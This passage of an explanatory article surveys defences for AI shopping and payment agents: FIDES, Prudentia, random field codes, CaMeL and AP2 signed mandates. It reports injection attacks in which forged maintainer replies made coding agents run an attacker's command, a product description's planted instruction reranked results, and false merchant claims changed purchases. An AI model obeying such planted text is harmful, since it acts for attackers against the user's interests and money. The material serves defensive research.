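The agent in the middle column read everything with the same model, so one untrusted item could block the rest of a task. FIDES recovered some of the loss by hiding untrusted items. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policy already allowed many tools to work with untrusted data and GPT-4o had trouble using the hidden variables. Its travel score rose to 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

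Hiding text from an agent can also lead it to guess. In one banking task, the user asked for a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The agent couldn't see the transactions' descriptions, so it judged one suspicious by its size and changed the password. A shopping agent that can't read reviews might pick a kettle on price alone.

AgentDojo does not include a shop, which would probably be a harder case. Outsiders write most of what a shop's agent reads, so a cautious marketplace would mark nearly every record as untrusted. Its agent could search, summarise and compare, but would need approval for almost any purchase based on what it had read. If the marketplace trusted everything from registered sellers, the agent could buy without approval, but a planted listing would also count as trusted. A compromise would be to trust some fields for some purposes. For example, the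 agent could rely on a price that the checkout will confirm, but not on the product description.

Another option is to ask a person to vouch for the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, added this to FIDES in a system called Prudentia. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of each of the ten actions. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). This approach suits an email from a colleague better than a page of reviews, because few shoppers would read 36 reviews before vouching for them.

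Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on copies of GitLab and Reddit, where it trusted the sites' own buttons and hid user-written text. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading anyone's text. An agent could likewise reorder a kettle without seeing any reviews, but it would need them to find the best-reviewed one.

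### Forged labels

Author labels protect an agent only if attackers can't forge them. Many agents show the model the author's name as text beside the comment instead of keeping it in separate software. An attacker can then imitate that format inside a comment, and the model may mistake part of the comment for an entry by someone else.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the study with the fake review that made agents click "Buy Now", also tried this trick on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the attack, a comment on a software project appeared to contain a reply from one of its maintainers. The user had asked for the maintainer's fix, so the agent ran the attacker's command. Models often accepted the imitation even when its punctuation was wrong. A shop that passes reviews to a model in this way could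 face forged "verified purchase" marks.

Choi and colleagues then tested defences on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Ordinary planted commands worked only 0.2% of the time on the unprotected agent, but forged data worked 49.1% of the time:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting each tool | 22.2% | 81.4% |
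| Strict label tracking (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

The table shows that rules limiting each tool reduced the risk, although a Cloud Security Alliance briefing on this work in July 2026 said that only provenance tracking and randomised identifiers did. Provenance tracking does make agents less useful, as the briefing said. It is also easy to get wrong. A less strict version of CaMeL let 23.1% of attacks through because a bug dropped the untrusted label when the reading model extracted a value.

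Random codes change a field name such as "name" to something like "name_f7x9k2", which an attacker can't predict. The codes failed when the agent had to process a whole list, for example to add up every transaction, because the agent included the fake entry even though its code was wrong. Averaging a kettle's ratings is the same kind of task.

### Signed purchases

Payments rely more on signatures. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 so that merchants and payment companies could check what a shopper had authorised an agent to buy. Its original version uses three signed documents called mandates. An intent mandate records what the shopper wants, a cart mandate lists the exact items and price, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. If anyone changes a mandate after it is signed, the signature no longer matches.

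*Whispers of Wealth*, which first appeared in January 2026, tested the stage between the intent and the cart. The researchers built a working AP2 shopping system with four agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In the attack, one merchant's product description included an instruction to rank that merchant's shoes first. The shopping agent read the description while comparing products, before the shopper had approved any cart.

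Without the instruction, the system never put an unsuitable product first in ten trials. With it, the merchant's shoes came first in all ten, and in six they clearly conflicted with what the shopper wanted, such as a particular brand. Every signature remained valid, because the system signed the choice only after the merchant had influenced it.

The experiment used one request, one model and ten trials per condition. An attack that works only 74% of the time would still succeed in all ten trials about 5% of the time. The test also measured only rankings, so the shopper could still have rejected the cart. Even so, it clearly shows that a choice can be manipulated even when the signature is valid.

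### The newer version of AP2

Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), it adds purchases made while the shopper is away and defences against reusing old mandates. A shopper can now sign an "open" mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a specific purchase within them. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover the product catalogue or how the agent decides what to buy.

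AP2's designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" in their security document and rely on limits to contain the damage, as Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They tested AP2's new version and found that its sample agent for shoppers who are present set no limits.

Of the attacks tested, the hardest to stop was a false statement from a merchant that contained no instruction. For example, the merchant said that the cheaper of two products had been discontinued and that the more expensive one was its successor. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this attack changed the agent's choice in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. The rate was 41.1% with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5, which sometimes checked the stock claim with the merchant or suggested another product.

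Louck and colleagues also ran 68 of the manipulated purchases through checks that compared the signed cart with the listing. The checks rejected none of them, because each cart contained a real product at its advertised price.

Limits stopped cruder tampering. A list of approved payees blocked all 634 payments redirected to an attacker, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling missed all 597 unrequested extras because they didn't change the total. Comparing the cart with the listing would catch them.

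To guard against false facts, Louck and colleagues propose that the agent ask the shopper to confirm whenever it picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This flagged all 68 manipulated purchases. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests in which a more expensive product was the right choice and the shopper had given no budget. If the shopper gives a budget, the agent doesn't ask for confirmation. This avoids needless interruptions, but a shopper with a $50 limit would get no warning if a false claim moved them from a $30 kettle to the $45 one.

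The channel through which text arrives can also mislead an agent. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when Louck and colleagues pasted it into the chat, but followed the claim in all 12 trials when it found the same sentence on a web page.

Signed mandates remain useful in disputes because they can show what the shopper approved and what the merchant agreed to sell. They would be more useful if the merchant also had to sign the description that the agent read. A merchant then couldn't delete a false claim and deny having written it, though the signature wouldn't make the description true.

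### What weaker signals cost to fake

Marketplaces also have simpler evidence about who is behind a listing or review. The table gives a cheap way round each signal, with rough costs based on the kettle example:

| Signal | Cheap way round it | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Verified-purchase mark | Refund real buyers | About $35 per review |
| Age of seller account | Wait, or hijack an old account | Time, or the cost of a stolen login |
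| Seller identity check | Use someone else's documents | Depends on how thorough the check is |
| Edit history | Put the false claim in from the start | Almost nothing |
| Agreement between sources | Feed the same claim to all of them | Low if they copy each other |

A verified-purchase mark shows that the marketplace has a record of the reviewer buying the product. It stops people from posting reviews of things they never ordered, but the buyers that sellers recruit through Facebook groups do place orders. If the kettle seller normally makes $10 on a $45 sale, refunding the buyer turns that into a $35 loss. In the earlier example with eight honest reviews, three glowing fakes raised the kettle's median score from 8 to 9. Those three would cost the seller about $105, which the profit from 11 extra sales would cover.

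In a scheme known as "brushing", a seller can get the mark for even less by ordering its own product through an account it controls, mailing something almost worthless to a stranger's address, and writing the review itself.

An old seller account is weak evidence of honesty, because a patient attacker can sell good products at a profit while the account ages. The account works better as a deterrent, because a seller who earns $500 a week from it has a lot to lose from a ban. The threat of a ban does little to deter a thief who has taken over the account.

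Identity checks matter mainly because they can make it harder for a banned seller to return. In the earlier example, if a thorough check raised the cost of returning from $1,000 to $5,000, a 5% weekly chance of detection would be enough to deter a seller, down from 25%. A check that accepts any scanned document would raise that cost much less.

An edit history is hard to forge if the marketplace keeps it, since an outside attacker would need access to the marketplace's systems or an insider's help. The history can show that a listing changed suddenly after two years without edits and, on a shared page, which seller changed it. It could also reveal merged listings like those in the Bountiful case. But if a claim was false from the day it was posted, the history will show no suspicious edit.

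Cross-checks work only if the sources are independent. Suppose each of three websites has a 10% chance of giving a false noise level for a $45 kettle. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three copy the manufacturer's specification sheet, the chance is still 10%. An independent laboratory's noise measurement would be much harder to fake, but few laboratories test such inexpensive kettles.

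A marketplace can use these signals to decide what to inspect first, such as a large edit by a new seller or a burst of five-star reviews. Letting an agent treat any of them as permission to act would be riskier, because an attacker would then know which signal to buy.

### What is already in use

Online marketplaces commonly use verified-purchase marks, seller identity checks and price checks, although they introduced these measures for human shoppers. Randomised identifiers are also in use. Choi and colleagues found that their "Buy Now" attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser because the browser gave page elements unpredictable codes.

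Microsoft announced in May 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, that developers could use FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Each developer still has to decide what to trust and which actions to restrict. Prudentia and the extra AP2 checks that Louck and colleagues designed remain research proposals.

AP2 is somewhere in between. Its specification and sample code are public, but Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test for their August 2026 study, so they built their own. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol to that industry group, which develops open standards. According to PYMNTS, a working group there will review and further develop the protocol alongside Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related system for proving what a shopper authorised.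 The working group could still bring product descriptions within the protocol's scope.
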